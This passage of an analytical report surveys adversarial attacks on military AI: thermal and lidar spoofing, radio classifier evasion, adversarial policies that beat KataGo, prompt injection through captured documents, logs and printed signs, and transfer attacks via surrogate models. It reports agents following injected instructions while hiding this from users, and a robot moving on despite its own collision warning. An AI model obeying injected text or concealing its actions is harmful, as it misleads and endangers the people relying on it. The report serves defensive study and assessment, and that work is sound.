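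*Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* (Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues, 2020) reports simulated attacks on a wireless signal classifier. The attacks greatly reduced the classifier's accuracy, but only when they accounted for the channel, which is how the signal travels to the receiver. An attack designed for one receiver did not work on another in a different place, although a single attack could fool several receivers if all of their channels were included in the calculation. The simulations also covered attackers with limited information about the channel, but an attacker still needs at least some idea of how signals travel to an enemy receiver, which may be hidden or moving.

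A force can avoid part of this problem by adding the disturbance to its own transmissions, so that the signal and the disturbance travel through the same channel and arrive together. *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications* (2019) calls this self-protection. The disturbance makes an eavesdropper's classifier get the modulation wrong, but, as with disguised speech, the intended receiver must still be able to read the message. *Dual-Domain Constraints* (2025) tests such a scheme on five simulated channels. This may be the most natural form of the attack for a military user, because it requires no access to the enemy's signals and no precise timing.

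Studies from 2025 and 2026 extend these attacks to other radio models, but without transmitting them to a separate receiver. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked a model that identifies individual transmitters by tiny imperfections in their hardware. They recorded real signals from ten commercial devices. With full knowledge of the model, an iterated attack made it misidentify 96.2% of the transmissions. A universal disturbance developed with almost no prior knowledge, using substitute devices and a substitute model, still reached 81.7%. The researchers added the disturbance on a computer, just before the classifier, which they describe as the worst case for the defender.

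*Evolutionary-based Transfer Learning for Physical Attack on End-to-End Autoencoder Communications* (2026) simulates an attack on a system whose transmitter and receiver are both neural networks. The attack still caused extra errors when the simulation included signal fading, timing errors and loss of power over distance, though these conditions could weaken it. *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Receivers with Unrolled LDPC Decoders* (2026) places the disturbance directly at the receiver's antennas and assumes perfect timing. It says its results establish a weakness in the model "rather than a realizable over-the-air attack".

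Digital tests are still relevant when an enemy can reach the data after reception. *Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Modulation Classifiers* (Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic, 2026) considers mobile networks in which components from different suppliers pass recorded signals to each other or store them for training. An intruder could alter the recorded data directly, without sending anything over the radio channel. Military networks that share signals between sites could have the same weakness.

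### Heat

A heat camera measures infrared radiation, which depends on more than temperature. A surface emits some radiation itself and reflects some from its surroundings. For an opaque surface, the total is roughly

ε σ*T*<sup>4</sup> + (1 − ε) σ*T*<sub>s</sub><sup>4</sup>

where *T* is the temperature of the surface, *T*<sub>s</sub> is the temperature of the surroundings, σ is a physical constant and ε is the emissivity, a number from 0 to 1 that describes how well the surface emits heat. Aluminium foil has a low emissivity, so a piece of foil on a warm person looks cold to the camera even when it is as warm as the clothes around it. An attacker can therefore make a pattern without heating or cooling anything. The formula also implies a limit. If the surface and its surroundings are equally warm, the total is σ*T*<sup>4</sup> whatever the emissivity is, and the pattern disappears.

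In *AdvDyn* (2026), Chen, Zheng and colleagues optimised a coarse pattern of hot-looking and cold-looking squares for the upper body. Most of the researchers work at China's National University of Defense Technology. In digital tests, the pattern hid people from YOLOv5, a widely used detector, 81% of the time, compared with 5% for randomly placed patches. The researchers then made patches from foil and insulating tape and filmed people wearing them. A general-purpose patch worked 94% of the time indoors but much less well in front of city buildings, so they designed one pattern for the countryside and another for the city.

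They also built a device with 24 cells that change emissivity under a small voltage. It can switch from one pattern to the other when the wearer moves. The table shows how often the detector missed the person.

| Pattern | Foil, countryside | Foil, city | Switchable device, countryside | Switchable device, city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose | 82% | 53% | not tested | not tested |
| Countryside | 91% | 31% | 82% | 42% |
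| City | 69% | 80% | 69% | 56% |

Switching to the right pattern for the background raised the device's success rate by about 14 percentage points in each setting. However, the device did worse than foil patches with the right pattern, particularly in the city. The paper's summary reports success rates of up to 91.55% for dynamic patches, but the highest outdoor figures in its tables are for fixed foil patches, each made for one kind of background.

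The main physical tests involved one person at a time, 2 to 8 metres away. The team reports similar results beyond 15 metres, but most aerial surveillance is done from farther away, where a heat camera usually has too few pixels to resolve a small pattern. Results also depended on the detector. In digital tests, the pattern made a newer detector, YOLOv8, miss people only 24% of the time. These are some of the most realistic results for any sensor other than an ordinary camera, but they provide little evidence on whether a foil pattern could hide a vehicle from a drone.

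### Lidar

Lidar fires laser pulses and measures how long each one takes to return. Light travels about 30 centimetres per nanosecond, so a pulse that returns after 200 nanoseconds has travelled 60 metres in total and hit something 30 metres away. Software combines many measurements into a three-dimensional cloud of points, in which a model detects vehicles, people and obstacles. Most research on attacking lidar concerns self-driving cars, but an unmanned military vehicle that uses lidar could have the same weaknesses.

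In an injection attack, the attacker shines a laser into a lidar sensor so that it records points where there is no object. In a removal attack, the laser makes the sensor lose real points. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark for testing lidar models, bases its attacks on what known devices can do. Early devices could inject 100 to 200 points, while a more recent one can inject up to 4,200 in any shape. The benchmark includes false objects that stay in one place, like a parked car, and others that move with the vehicle. The success of a removal attack depends on the width of the targeted sector.

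An attacker can also do this without a laser. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes tests with ordinary flat mirrors, which redirect the sensor's pulses. A mirror can create a false obstacle or hide a real object. In controlled physical experiments, the mirrors disrupted object detection in Autoware, a software package for self-driving vehicles, and triggered dangerous driving behaviour. The attack works because the sensor processes each pulse as if it had travelled in a straight line to the object and back. Training against adversarial examples would not address the cause, because the attack does not exploit a weakness in a trained model.

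Some vehicles also use lidar to work out their own position by matching each new scan to earlier ones. Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026), in *D-SLAMSpoof*, misled this process by injecting false points in patterns that changed over time. The attack worked even in cities and indoors, where plenty of real features had usually prevented such attacks. A fairly simple defence was to compare the lidar results with measurements from inertial sensors, which most autonomous vehicles carry and which measure movement directly. This revealed the attack and reduced the error in position.

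A successful attack on a lidar does not always cause an accident. *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) traces how false readings spread through a vehicle's software. Removing an object from the lidar data leads to a collision only if the vehicle relies more on its lidar than on its other sensors, the attack is nearly continuous, and the hidden object is close.

### What limits the attacker

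| Sensor | What the attacker can change | What makes it difficult | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAR | Reflectors on or near the target; false radar signals | Unknown viewing angle; exact placement; retraining by the defender | Digital tests and simulations |
| Sound | The attacker's own speech before transmission; sound played near a microphone | The listener must still understand; static and background noise | Digital tests; physical tests in quiet rooms |
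| Radio | The attacker's own signal; a second signal sent to the receiver | The channel; timing; the intended receiver must still decode the message | Digital tests and simulated channels |
| Heat | The emissivity of a surface | Background; distance; too little difference in temperature | Physical tests on people at short range |
| Lidar | Extra laser pulses; mirrors | Aim and timing for lasers; position and angle for mirrors | Physical tests |

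Much of the difference between sensors comes from how much control the attacker has over the geometry. Someone who sets up a mirror beside a road knows roughly where vehicles will pass, but someone hiding a tank from a radar satellite may not know where the satellite will be, and has to find an arrangement that works from many directions. This makes the attack much less effective, as the drop from 99.2% to 69.1% in the *SAIPAS* simulation suggests, even though the attacker there had four reflectors instead of one.

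Attackers who transmit energy with a radar emitter, radio jammer or laser also risk revealing the device's position. Passive objects such as reflectors, foil and mirrors send out no signals of their own. They are cheap and need no power supply, but except for switchable surfaces, they cannot adapt when the sensor or the background changes.

An attack on one kind of sensor usually leaves the others working, which is one reason to combine them. However, Chen and colleagues cite patches that other researchers designed to fool ordinary and heat cameras at the same time. When they tested one of these designs on heat images, it hid people in only 21% of cases.

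## How are systems that act or read text manipulated?

The attacks described so far change paint, echoes or radio waves. Some systems also respond to what other people do or write, which may make them easier to attack. An opponent who behaves in ways that training did not cover can defeat software that has learned to fight or drive. A system built on a language model may follow instructions that an enemy has put in a document, a log file or a sign. Researchers have demonstrated both weaknesses many times, but almost always on civilian systems.

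### Opponents that exploit a learned agent

Reinforcement learning produces a policy, a rule π(*a* | *s*) that gives the probability of each action *a* in each state *s*. Developers often train agents for contests by self-play, against copies or earlier versions of themselves. The agents therefore learn mostly from situations that such opponents create.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, tested what happens when an opponent behaves differently. In one of their simulated games, a humanoid robot tries to run past another to a finish line. They took runners that had already learned by self-play, left them unchanged, and trained a new opponent only to beat them. If *T* is the rule that gives the next state from both players' actions, the new opponent faces

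*T*<sub>α</sub>(*s*, *a*) = *T*(*s*, *a*, *v*), with *v* drawn from π<sub>v</sub>(*v* | *s*)

where *a* is its own action, *v* is the victim's action and π<sub>v</sub> is the victim's policy. Since π<sub>v</sub> never changes, the victim is just another part of the environment, and finding a way to beat it is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. The attacker needs to play against the victim many times but does not need to see its parameters.

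The resulting opponent, called an adversarial policy, won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal opponent. It never stood up but fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner then fell over or failed to reach the line. To find out why, Gleave and colleagues hid the opponent's position from the runner. The runner then won 99% of games against the adversarial policy, although it did worse than before against a normal opponent. The attack therefore worked through what the runner observed, not through physical contact. Training the adversarial policy took less than 3% of the steps needed to train the runner.

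Opponents that moved at random or lay still won less than 1% of games of this kind, so the attacker had to search for odd behaviour that worked, as with changes to an image. The attack was also less reliable when the rules limited it. In a sumo game, where a player who falls over loses at once, the adversarial policy knelt instead and did worse than normal opponents against two of the three victims.

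### Beating superhuman Go programs

The robots in these games were not very skilled, so a stronger agent might have resisted the attack. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board and capture groups of each other's stones by surrounding them. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its parameters.

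The researchers' first adversary tricked the Go program KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead, but it lost all 1,000 games after the researchers added a fixed rule against such passes. They then trained a new adversary against the protected program. It used a different method, letting KataGo build a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring.

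Go programs search ahead before each move, and the usual measure of this search is "visits", roughly the number of positions examined. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, but the second adversary beat it in 97.3% of games. At 10 million visits, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. For most of a typical lost game, KataGo calculated its chance of winning at over 99%, often until one move before the capture, so an operator watching that number would have had almost no warning.

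The adversary is a poor Go player and loses to amateurs. An agent's ranking against ordinary opponents therefore does not predict how it will do against an opponent trained to exploit it. *SUB-PLAY* (2024) explains the weakness using game theory. A limited amount of self-play training is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, a set of strategies that leaves opponents nothing to exploit.

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions with the ring trap to its training. The existing adversary soon won almost no games, but after further training it won 47% of games against the improved program at 4,096 visits. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested later versions of this defence and two other defences, each time training new adversaries against the defended program.

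| Defence | Visits per move by the defended program | Win rate of a new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of the trap in training (December 2023 version) | 512 | 91% |
| More such examples (May 2024 version) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. After nine rounds of retraining, the program lost only a few percent of games to attacks it had already faced, and the adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. A test that used only known attacks would have made the program look nearly safe, but some new attacks still beat it reliably. Most of these were variations on the ring trap, which people can easily learn to avoid.

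### Vehicles and combat aircraft

Other road users control part of what an autonomous vehicle observes. In a simulation described in *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a person who could not cross the road to reach a robot still stopped it from working by loitering near a corner. *Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors* (2024) describes a simulated car that learns to brake or change lanes in ways that disturb a self-driving car but look like human driving. An enemy might be able to stop an unmanned supply vehicle in the same way, without doing anything a guard would recognise as an attack. However, according to *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), physical attacks on learned driving policies, including those that use surrounding vehicles, are costly, sensitive to conditions and often hard to generalise.

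Air combat looks closer to Go because the opponent is trying to win. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes an agent that beat a graduate of the US Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0 in simulation. Machine-learning agents have since flown real fighters. According to Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing’s AI agent Centaur successfully tested on Saab Gripen E fighter*, one controlled a Gripen in mock combat against another Gripen flown by a human.

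Some evidence suggests that such agents do worse against unfamiliar opponents. In *Interpretable DRL-based Maneuver Decision of UCAV Dogfight* (2024), a simulated combat drone did well overall against eight opponents whose strategies it had not met in training, but its performance fell sharply in some conditions. *AgilePE* (2026), which tested pursuit and evasion on real quadcopters, notes that agents trained against scripted opponents often overfit to a narrow set of behaviours. None of these opponents had trained specifically to exploit the agent, so the results don't show how well an adversarial policy would work.

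There are several reasons to doubt that the Go results carry over directly:

- **Access.** The second Go adversary needed about six years' worth of computing on a single graphics processor, and its training consisted of games against KataGo itself. An enemy cannot normally play millions of practice fights against a classified agent. But one of the researchers learned the ring trap from game records and used it without a computer's help to win over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.
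- **Information.** Both Go players see the whole board, and a stone goes exactly where the player puts it. Pilots have incomplete information, and their aircraft do not respond perfectly. DARPA (2023) reported some differences between simulation and live flights of its combat agents, so a trick found in a simulator might fail in the air.
- **The cost of strange behaviour.** A Go adversary can make terrible moves for most of the game as long as its trap works in the end. A pilot who flies that badly may be shot down first. The sumo results suggest that this kind of limit matters.
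- **Other safeguards.** Test aircraft carry safety pilots. Edwards Air Force Base reports that those on the X-62A, the American test aircraft, never had to switch off the AI in its dogfights, but operational drones would have no pilot on board.

In other ways Go should be easier to defend, because the attacker can only place a stone or pass, and the program is far better than any human. The Go results are therefore good evidence that high skill doesn't remove exploitable weaknesses, but weak evidence of how easily an enemy could find one in a particular aircraft.

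### Instructions hidden in data

Language models have a different weakness. A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and repeatedly calculates

*P*(next token | all tokens so far)

The model's input sequence may contain the developer's rules, the user's request and a document to summarise. Developers can mark where each part begins and train the model to give some parts priority, but the model processes all of them in the same way. Whether it treats a sentence in the document as information or as an order depends on patterns learned in training, not a fixed barrier.

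In a prompt injection attack, the attacker puts instructions into text that a model will read. Suppose an analyst uses a model to summarise fifty captured messages, and the enemy has added a passage to one of them telling the model to leave out a certain unit. If the model follows this instruction, the analyst receives a fluent summary with the unit missing. The attacker needs only a way to add the text, not gradients or access to the computer.

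Older software had a similar problem called SQL injection, in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. Programmers can prevent it by sending the command and the data separately. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns that language models have no equivalent separation, so prompt injection may never be fully preventable, as ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* reports. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* calls the models "inherently confusable" and advises developers to plan for the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. A model that only writes summaries can mislead its reader, but an agent, which can also send messages, change files or run commands, can do damage before anyone reads its output.

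### What the public competitions found

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the largest public test of such agents, held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 participants competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents based on 22 language models in 44 scenarios. The agents had simulated tools and had to follow rules, such as not revealing another patient's medical records. Of 1.8 million attempts, over 60,000 (about 3.4%) made an agent break its rules, and every model failed repeatedly.

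Attacks placed in outside material, such as a web page or log entry, succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly to the agent. These rates are higher than 3.4% because they count sessions, which could apparently include several attempts. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, at 36.8% against 4.2%. This is a problem for military users, who have a lot of control over who can type to an agent but much less over what an enemy writes in the material it reads.

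*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second competition. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took a harmful action and its final answer to the user gave no sign of it. Participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios.

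An enemy can repeat an attack that has only a 0.5% chance of success. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 would be 1 − 0.995<sup>100</sup>, or about 39%. Real attempts are not independent, and these participants had advantages that an enemy would usually lack. They could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

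The models in both competitions are now old, and newer ones may do better. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that training a model against an automated attacker steadily improved its resistance to injections, including in tests not used in training. However, adaptive attacks have beaten defences that were reported to block every attack. *AutoDojo* (2026) finds that the most resistant agents restricted where the inputs to each tool could come from, rather than relying on detecting malicious text.

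### Signs that redirect drones and robots

Some robots use vision-language models, which process images and text together and can describe a scene or choose an action. Such a model can read a sign in the camera's view, so an attacker can put instructions on a sign without accessing any data link. A detector that only locates and classifies objects does not have this weakness because it does not follow written instructions.

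*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) attacked systems based on two models, GPT-4o and the smaller InternVL. In one test, a drone had to choose a safe roof for an emergency landing, and the attacker wanted it to land on a crowded one. In another, a drone was looking for a particular police car, and the attacker wanted it to follow a decoy. The researchers optimised the signs on one set of images and tested them on new ones. They also printed signs and photographed them with a small robot car's camera. The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted.

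| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Drone tracking | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot car, sign nearby | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

InternVL often gave the attacker's answer even with no sign present, so the sign caused only some of its errors. GPT-4o was more accurate without signs but easier to redirect with them, which Burbano and colleagues attribute to its better ability to read text. In one robot-car test, GPT-4o's output included a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, but it still directed the car to go ahead because of the sign.

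These attackers could query the model and knew its standing instructions, advantages an enemy might not have. The camera must also be close enough to read the words, so a drone at high altitude would be harder to attack. People can read the signs too, but signs in Chinese and Spanish also worked and would attract less attention where few people know those languages. *The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI* (2025) describes a related attack that uses text left in a robot's surroundings, such as on a wall, and requires no access to the model.

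Some signs matter, so a system should not ignore all written text. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) reports tests with a real robot arm controlled by GPT-4o. Words in a nearby artwork made the arm refuse a legitimate task, but in another test it ignored a handwritten warning that the paint on an object was wet. The researchers added a defence that corrected both errors. A military robot would face the same difficulty with a minefield warning, which could be genuine or placed by an enemy to close a road.

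### Language models in military service

Language models are now in wide military use. The Pentagon's AI portal, GenAI.mil, had recorded almost 1.7 million users by July (Kelley, 2026), and the Pentagon approved ChatGPT for unclassified work in August after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026). Much of this use is probably office work, where a successful injection might leak a document or distort a summary.

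The stakes are higher in intelligence and targeting. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Claude through the Maven Smart System to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. Kane and Chaudhry worry that fluent recommendations with precise coordinates will make operators too trusting, and they criticise a rule requiring the Pentagon to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of release. If a model in such a system reads intercepted messages, captured files or social media posts, the enemy has written some of its input. There is no public information on how much of this material reaches the model or what checks it passes through first.

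Network defence may be the most exposed use, because the attacker's activity produces the data that the defender's agent examines. The US Army's Project Griffin is meant to provide agents that read feeds from network sensors and automatically take defensive action. An intruder can often influence what appears in a log, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* gives malicious log entries as one example of indirect injection. A successful injection could make an agent ignore an intrusion or block the Army's own users.

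Wayne Sok, a product manager for the Army's cyber defence, asks companies for help to avoid enlarging the "attack surface", the number of places where an enemy can attack (Lawrence, 2026, *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs*). He warns that "if the adversaries attack our agents, now we’re exposed", describing a risk, not an attack that had happened. The Army wants the agent system to include a switch that stops pending actions within seconds and a way to undo commands.

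*ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that Army Cyber Command already uses AI agents in the Army's part of the defence network, under human supervision, after training them in an isolated environment. The commander said in October that none of the agents "have strayed to this point". That remark is about whether the agents have stayed within their limits, so it doesn't show whether anyone has tried to inject instructions into them.

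There appear to be no public reports of a prompt injection or an adversarial policy succeeding against a fielded military system. Armed forces would have good reasons to keep such a case secret. They might also not know about it, since the second competition showed that an agent can carry out an injected instruction and then give its user a normal-looking answer.

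## Why does an attacker not need the trained model?

An attack designed on one model often works on another trained for the same task, which researchers call transfer. An enemy who has never seen a military classifier can therefore practise on a stand-in. An enemy can also learn from a system's answers, search for a pattern that disrupts many models, or change an object's appearance in a way that the training data probably didn't include. These methods are usually less reliable than having the model itself, and their measured success rates range from almost zero to over 90%.

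### Surrogates

A surrogate is a model that the attacker trains or downloads to stand in for the target. The attacker can see the surrogate's parameters, so all the gradient methods described earlier work on it. Once a change fools the surrogate, the attacker tries it on the target. The transfer rate is the share of inputs that the target gets right before the change and wrong after it.

Szegedy's group noticed transfer in 2013, and Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, developed it into a general method of attack. They split a set of handwritten digits into five parts and trained a separate model on each. When the models were neural networks, at least 49% of the digits altered to fool one network also fooled each of the others. For logistic regression, a much simpler method, the rate was above 94%. The changes were large, at 0.3 per pixel on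 a scale from 0 to 1.

Attacks transferred less evenly between different types of model. Whichever type the researchers used to design the altered digits, a decision tree misclassified at least 47% of them and a neural network at most 38%.

### Learning from the target's answers

An attacker who can send inputs to the target can build a better surrogate by training it on the labels the target returns. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot and colleagues did this with classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. After 800 queries to each, the Amazon model misclassified 96% of their altered inputs and the Google model 89%. However, the researchers had created these models in their own accounts. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) describes an attack on a harder target, Google Cloud Vision. Google had trained it on its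 own data, and the attackers did not know how or on which pictures.

If the target returns scores as well as labels, the attacker can do without a surrogate and estimate the gradient directly. The attacker picks a random direction *u*, moves the input a small distance σ along it and then the same distance the other way, and compares the two losses:

[*L*(*x* + σ*u*) − *L*(*x* − σ*u*)] / 2σ

This gives the slope of the loss in one direction. Averaging over many directions gives an estimate of the whole gradient, but a picture has thousands of pixels, so a good estimate takes many queries.

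An enemy can't normally send thousands of pictures to a classifier inside a foreign command network. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, point out that operators can largely stop query attacks by limiting the number of queries. A transfer attack queries the target only once, when the attacker uses it for real, so a query limit doesn't stop it.

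An attacker may be able to query a similar product instead of the military model. The Pentagon uses versions of language models that are sold to the public, though the military versions may have different instructions and safeguards. An attack developed by querying one model can also work on another. Zhang and colleagues cite success rates of 34–68% for FAKEBOB, the attack on speaker recognition, when its developers transferred it between models.

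### Patterns for many models at once

An attacker who doesn't know which model the enemy uses can optimise one change to the input against several surrogate models at once. This averages over models in the same way that expectation over transformation averages over viewing conditions.

*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) reports rounded, preliminary figures for attacks on GPT-4o, a commercial model that is now old. Attacks designed on a single surrogate succeeded 13% or 16% of the time, those designed on two together 41%, and those designed on four 45%. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), however, changes designed on four models at once fooled those four more than 99% of the time but fooled four models with a different type of network only 32–68% of the time.

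A pattern must also work on many vehicles and from many views, which weakens it further. Shrestha and colleagues optimised a separate printable decal for each of 24 simulated aerial views, and every one stopped the model from detecting the vehicle. A single decal designed for all vehicles worked in only 10 of the 24 views. An army painting its trucks needs a general pattern like this one, because it can't repaint a truck each time a drone's view of it changes.

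### Changing appearance without a model

An attacker's easiest option is to guess what the training images left out, as the Russians may have done with their striped trucks. How well a guess works can vary widely between models. Shrestha and colleagues tested an ordinary cargo marking as a comparison for their optimised decals. It made CLIPSeg, a model that looks for whatever a text prompt describes, miss 33–37% of the vehicles it had found without the marking. Four ordinary object detectors missed only 1–5%. An unfamiliar background can have a similar effect. In RAND's drone trial, a model trained on satellite images of mostly urban areas often labelled a Jeep in the desert as a building, even with no patch on it, although it still marked the Jeep as an object in most frames.

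An attacker who guesses has no surrogate model to test the guess on, and can find out whether the paint works only by using it and watching what the enemy's drones do.

### Why attacks transfer

The linear model from earlier also shows how an attack can work on a model that the attacker has never seen. All its weights had the same size, and a white-box attacker could shift its score by 2.0. Suppose the attacker has only a surrogate, whose weights have the same sign as the target's for a share *p* of the inputs. Those inputs push the target's score the way the attacker wants and the rest push it back, so the total shift is

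2.0 × (2*p* − 1)

If the signs agree only as often as chance (*p* = 0.5), the attack does nothing. If they agree for 60% of the inputs, the shift is 0.4, which is a fifth of the white-box effect but twenty times the typical shift from random noise. An attacker who doesn't need to hide the change could match the white-box effect by moving each input five times as far. Real networks are not linear, but *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* found that the gradients of surrogates were correlated with those of their targets.

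The gradients are similar because models trained for the same task tend to learn the same useful patterns, including faint ones that people don't notice. Two models are more likely to share these patterns if their training data or designs are similar. Developers may also have built both models by adapting the same pretrained network, one already trained on a large general dataset.

Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, measured how much each of these matters. They trained 60 models to recognise manipulated pictures of faces, using six network designs, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training data. They then tried attacks designed on each model against every other model, 3,540 pairs in all. AutoAttack is a standard set of attacks, and CW-EOT averages over small rotations, shifts and changes of size. The table shows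 how many percentage points each shared property added to the transfer rate, with the others held fixed.

| What surrogate and target shared | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact network design | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Only the broad family of design | 3.7 | 7.1 |

All four properties helped the attacker, but their order of importance depended on the attack. The effect of pretraining suggests that adapting a component to a new task doesn't remove the weaknesses it came with. This matters for defence because many developers start from the same few public components.

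### What knowledge is worth to the attacker

Zhang and colleagues at RAND tested how much less effective an attack becomes when the attacker knows less about the target. The defender's model was a small network that classified 73% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. The researchers attacked it five times with the fast gradient sign method, varying what the attacker knew. An attacker who lacked the training data gathered a separate set, and one who didn't know the network's design guessed it incorrectly.

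| What the attacker knew | Accuracy lost (percentage points) | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, including the parameters | 65 | 8% |
| Training data and design | 63 | 10% |
| Training data only | 57 | 16% |
| Design only | 58 | 15% |
| Neither | 55 | 18% |

An attacker who knew nothing about the model still did 85% as much damage as one who knew everything. Stealing the parameters increased the damage by only 2 points for an attacker who already had the data and the design. The researchers also tested an attacker who had neither the data nor the design and whose surrogate model was trained on blurred images, to imitate a force whose cameras differ from the enemy's. The blurring weakened the attack by about 2 points and left the target model with 20% accuracy.

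These figures probably overstate how easy the attack would be in war. CIFAR-10 pictures are small and quite alike, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this may have let the attacker train a surrogate very similar to the target. In the experiment, the attacker could also change every pixel digitally. The researchers kept the networks simple because they had to train many, and better networks score far higher on the same pictures. The difference between 57 and 58 is too small to show whether data or design matters more. RAND recommends that the Pentagon run similar tests on the models it uses.

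Mamede and colleagues found a much bigger gap. Their white-box attacks succeeded almost every time, but the average success rate with one surrogate was 7% for AutoAttack and 20% for CW-EOT. The rate rose to 96% when they counted a picture as a success if at least one of the available surrogates and attacks worked on it. It was still 64% after they excluded every surrogate with the target's network design or its complete training data.

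The 64% is an upper bound, because the attacker would have to know which surrogate to use for each picture. An attacker who gets feedback from the target could come closer to it than one who has to paint a vehicle once without feedback. The result also means that testers, including red teams given no prior access to the model, can't conclude that a target is hard to fool because an attack from a single surrogate failed. The surrogate may have been a poor match for the target.

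### Where transfer is weak

Shrestha and colleagues tested transfer in simulated aerial images by optimising a roof decal using two models, SegFormer-B0 and RetinaNet, and then trying it on models not used in the design. The table shows how often an ordinary decal of the same size made each model lose a vehicle, and how many percentage points the optimised decal, limited to printable colours, added to that rate. Segmentation models label each pixel instead of drawing boxes around objects.

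| Model | Type | Used to design the decal? | Ordinary decal | Added by optimising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3 | Segmentation | No | 17.3% | 59.6 |
| FCN | Segmentation | No | 1.2% | 18.1 |
| SegFormer-B0 | Segmentation | Yes | 0.1% | 12.7 |
| CLIPSeg, asked for "a car" | Segmentation | No | 32.6% | 10.6 |
| UPerNet-ConvNeXt | Segmentation | No | 1.0% | 4.8 |
| UPerNet-Swin | Segmentation | No | 0.3% | 3.6 |
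| SegFormer-B2 | Segmentation | No | 0.0% | 1.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | Detector | No | 1.1% | 1.8 |
| RetinaNet | Detector | Yes | 3.4% | 1.7 |
| YOLOv8n | Detector | No | 3.7% | 0.5 |
| FCOS | Detector | No | 4.9% | 0.4 |

The decal did more damage to DeepLabv3 and FCN than to the segmentation model used to design it. But DeepLabv3 found only 27% of the vehicles even without a decal, so its very high figure comes from a poor model and a minority of the views. Similar design did not guarantee transfer, since SegFormer-B2 was hardly affected despite being in the same family as SegFormer-B0. The decal barely worked even on RetinaNet, so there was almost no attack to transfer to other detectors. The simulation used only three test vehicles, and a small test with printed decals did not detect any transfer.

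Attacks also transfer unevenly between radar classifiers. When Lemeire and colleagues optimised simulated reflectors against one classifier, the arrangement fooled that classifier 69.1% of the time and a second one 76.9% of the time. Attacks designed on the other classifiers were less effective when transferred, and MobileNetV2 was the most resistant target whichever surrogate they used. All five models were trained on the same collection of images. The researchers note that transfer may be weaker when the attacker's and defender's data differ, as they probably would if each force used its own radar.

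Transfer to commercial models depends heavily on the target. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) reports success rates of 68% on Claude 3.5 and 67% on GPT-4o for attacks designed on an open model. In *On Success and Simplicity* (2026), another attack designed on the same open model succeeded about 69% of the time on two small GPT-4.1 models, but only 33% and 47% on two small GPT-5 models. All of these commercial models are now old. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) finds that direct transfer works less well on closed commercial models, and attributes this to the larger gap between them and the available surrogate models.

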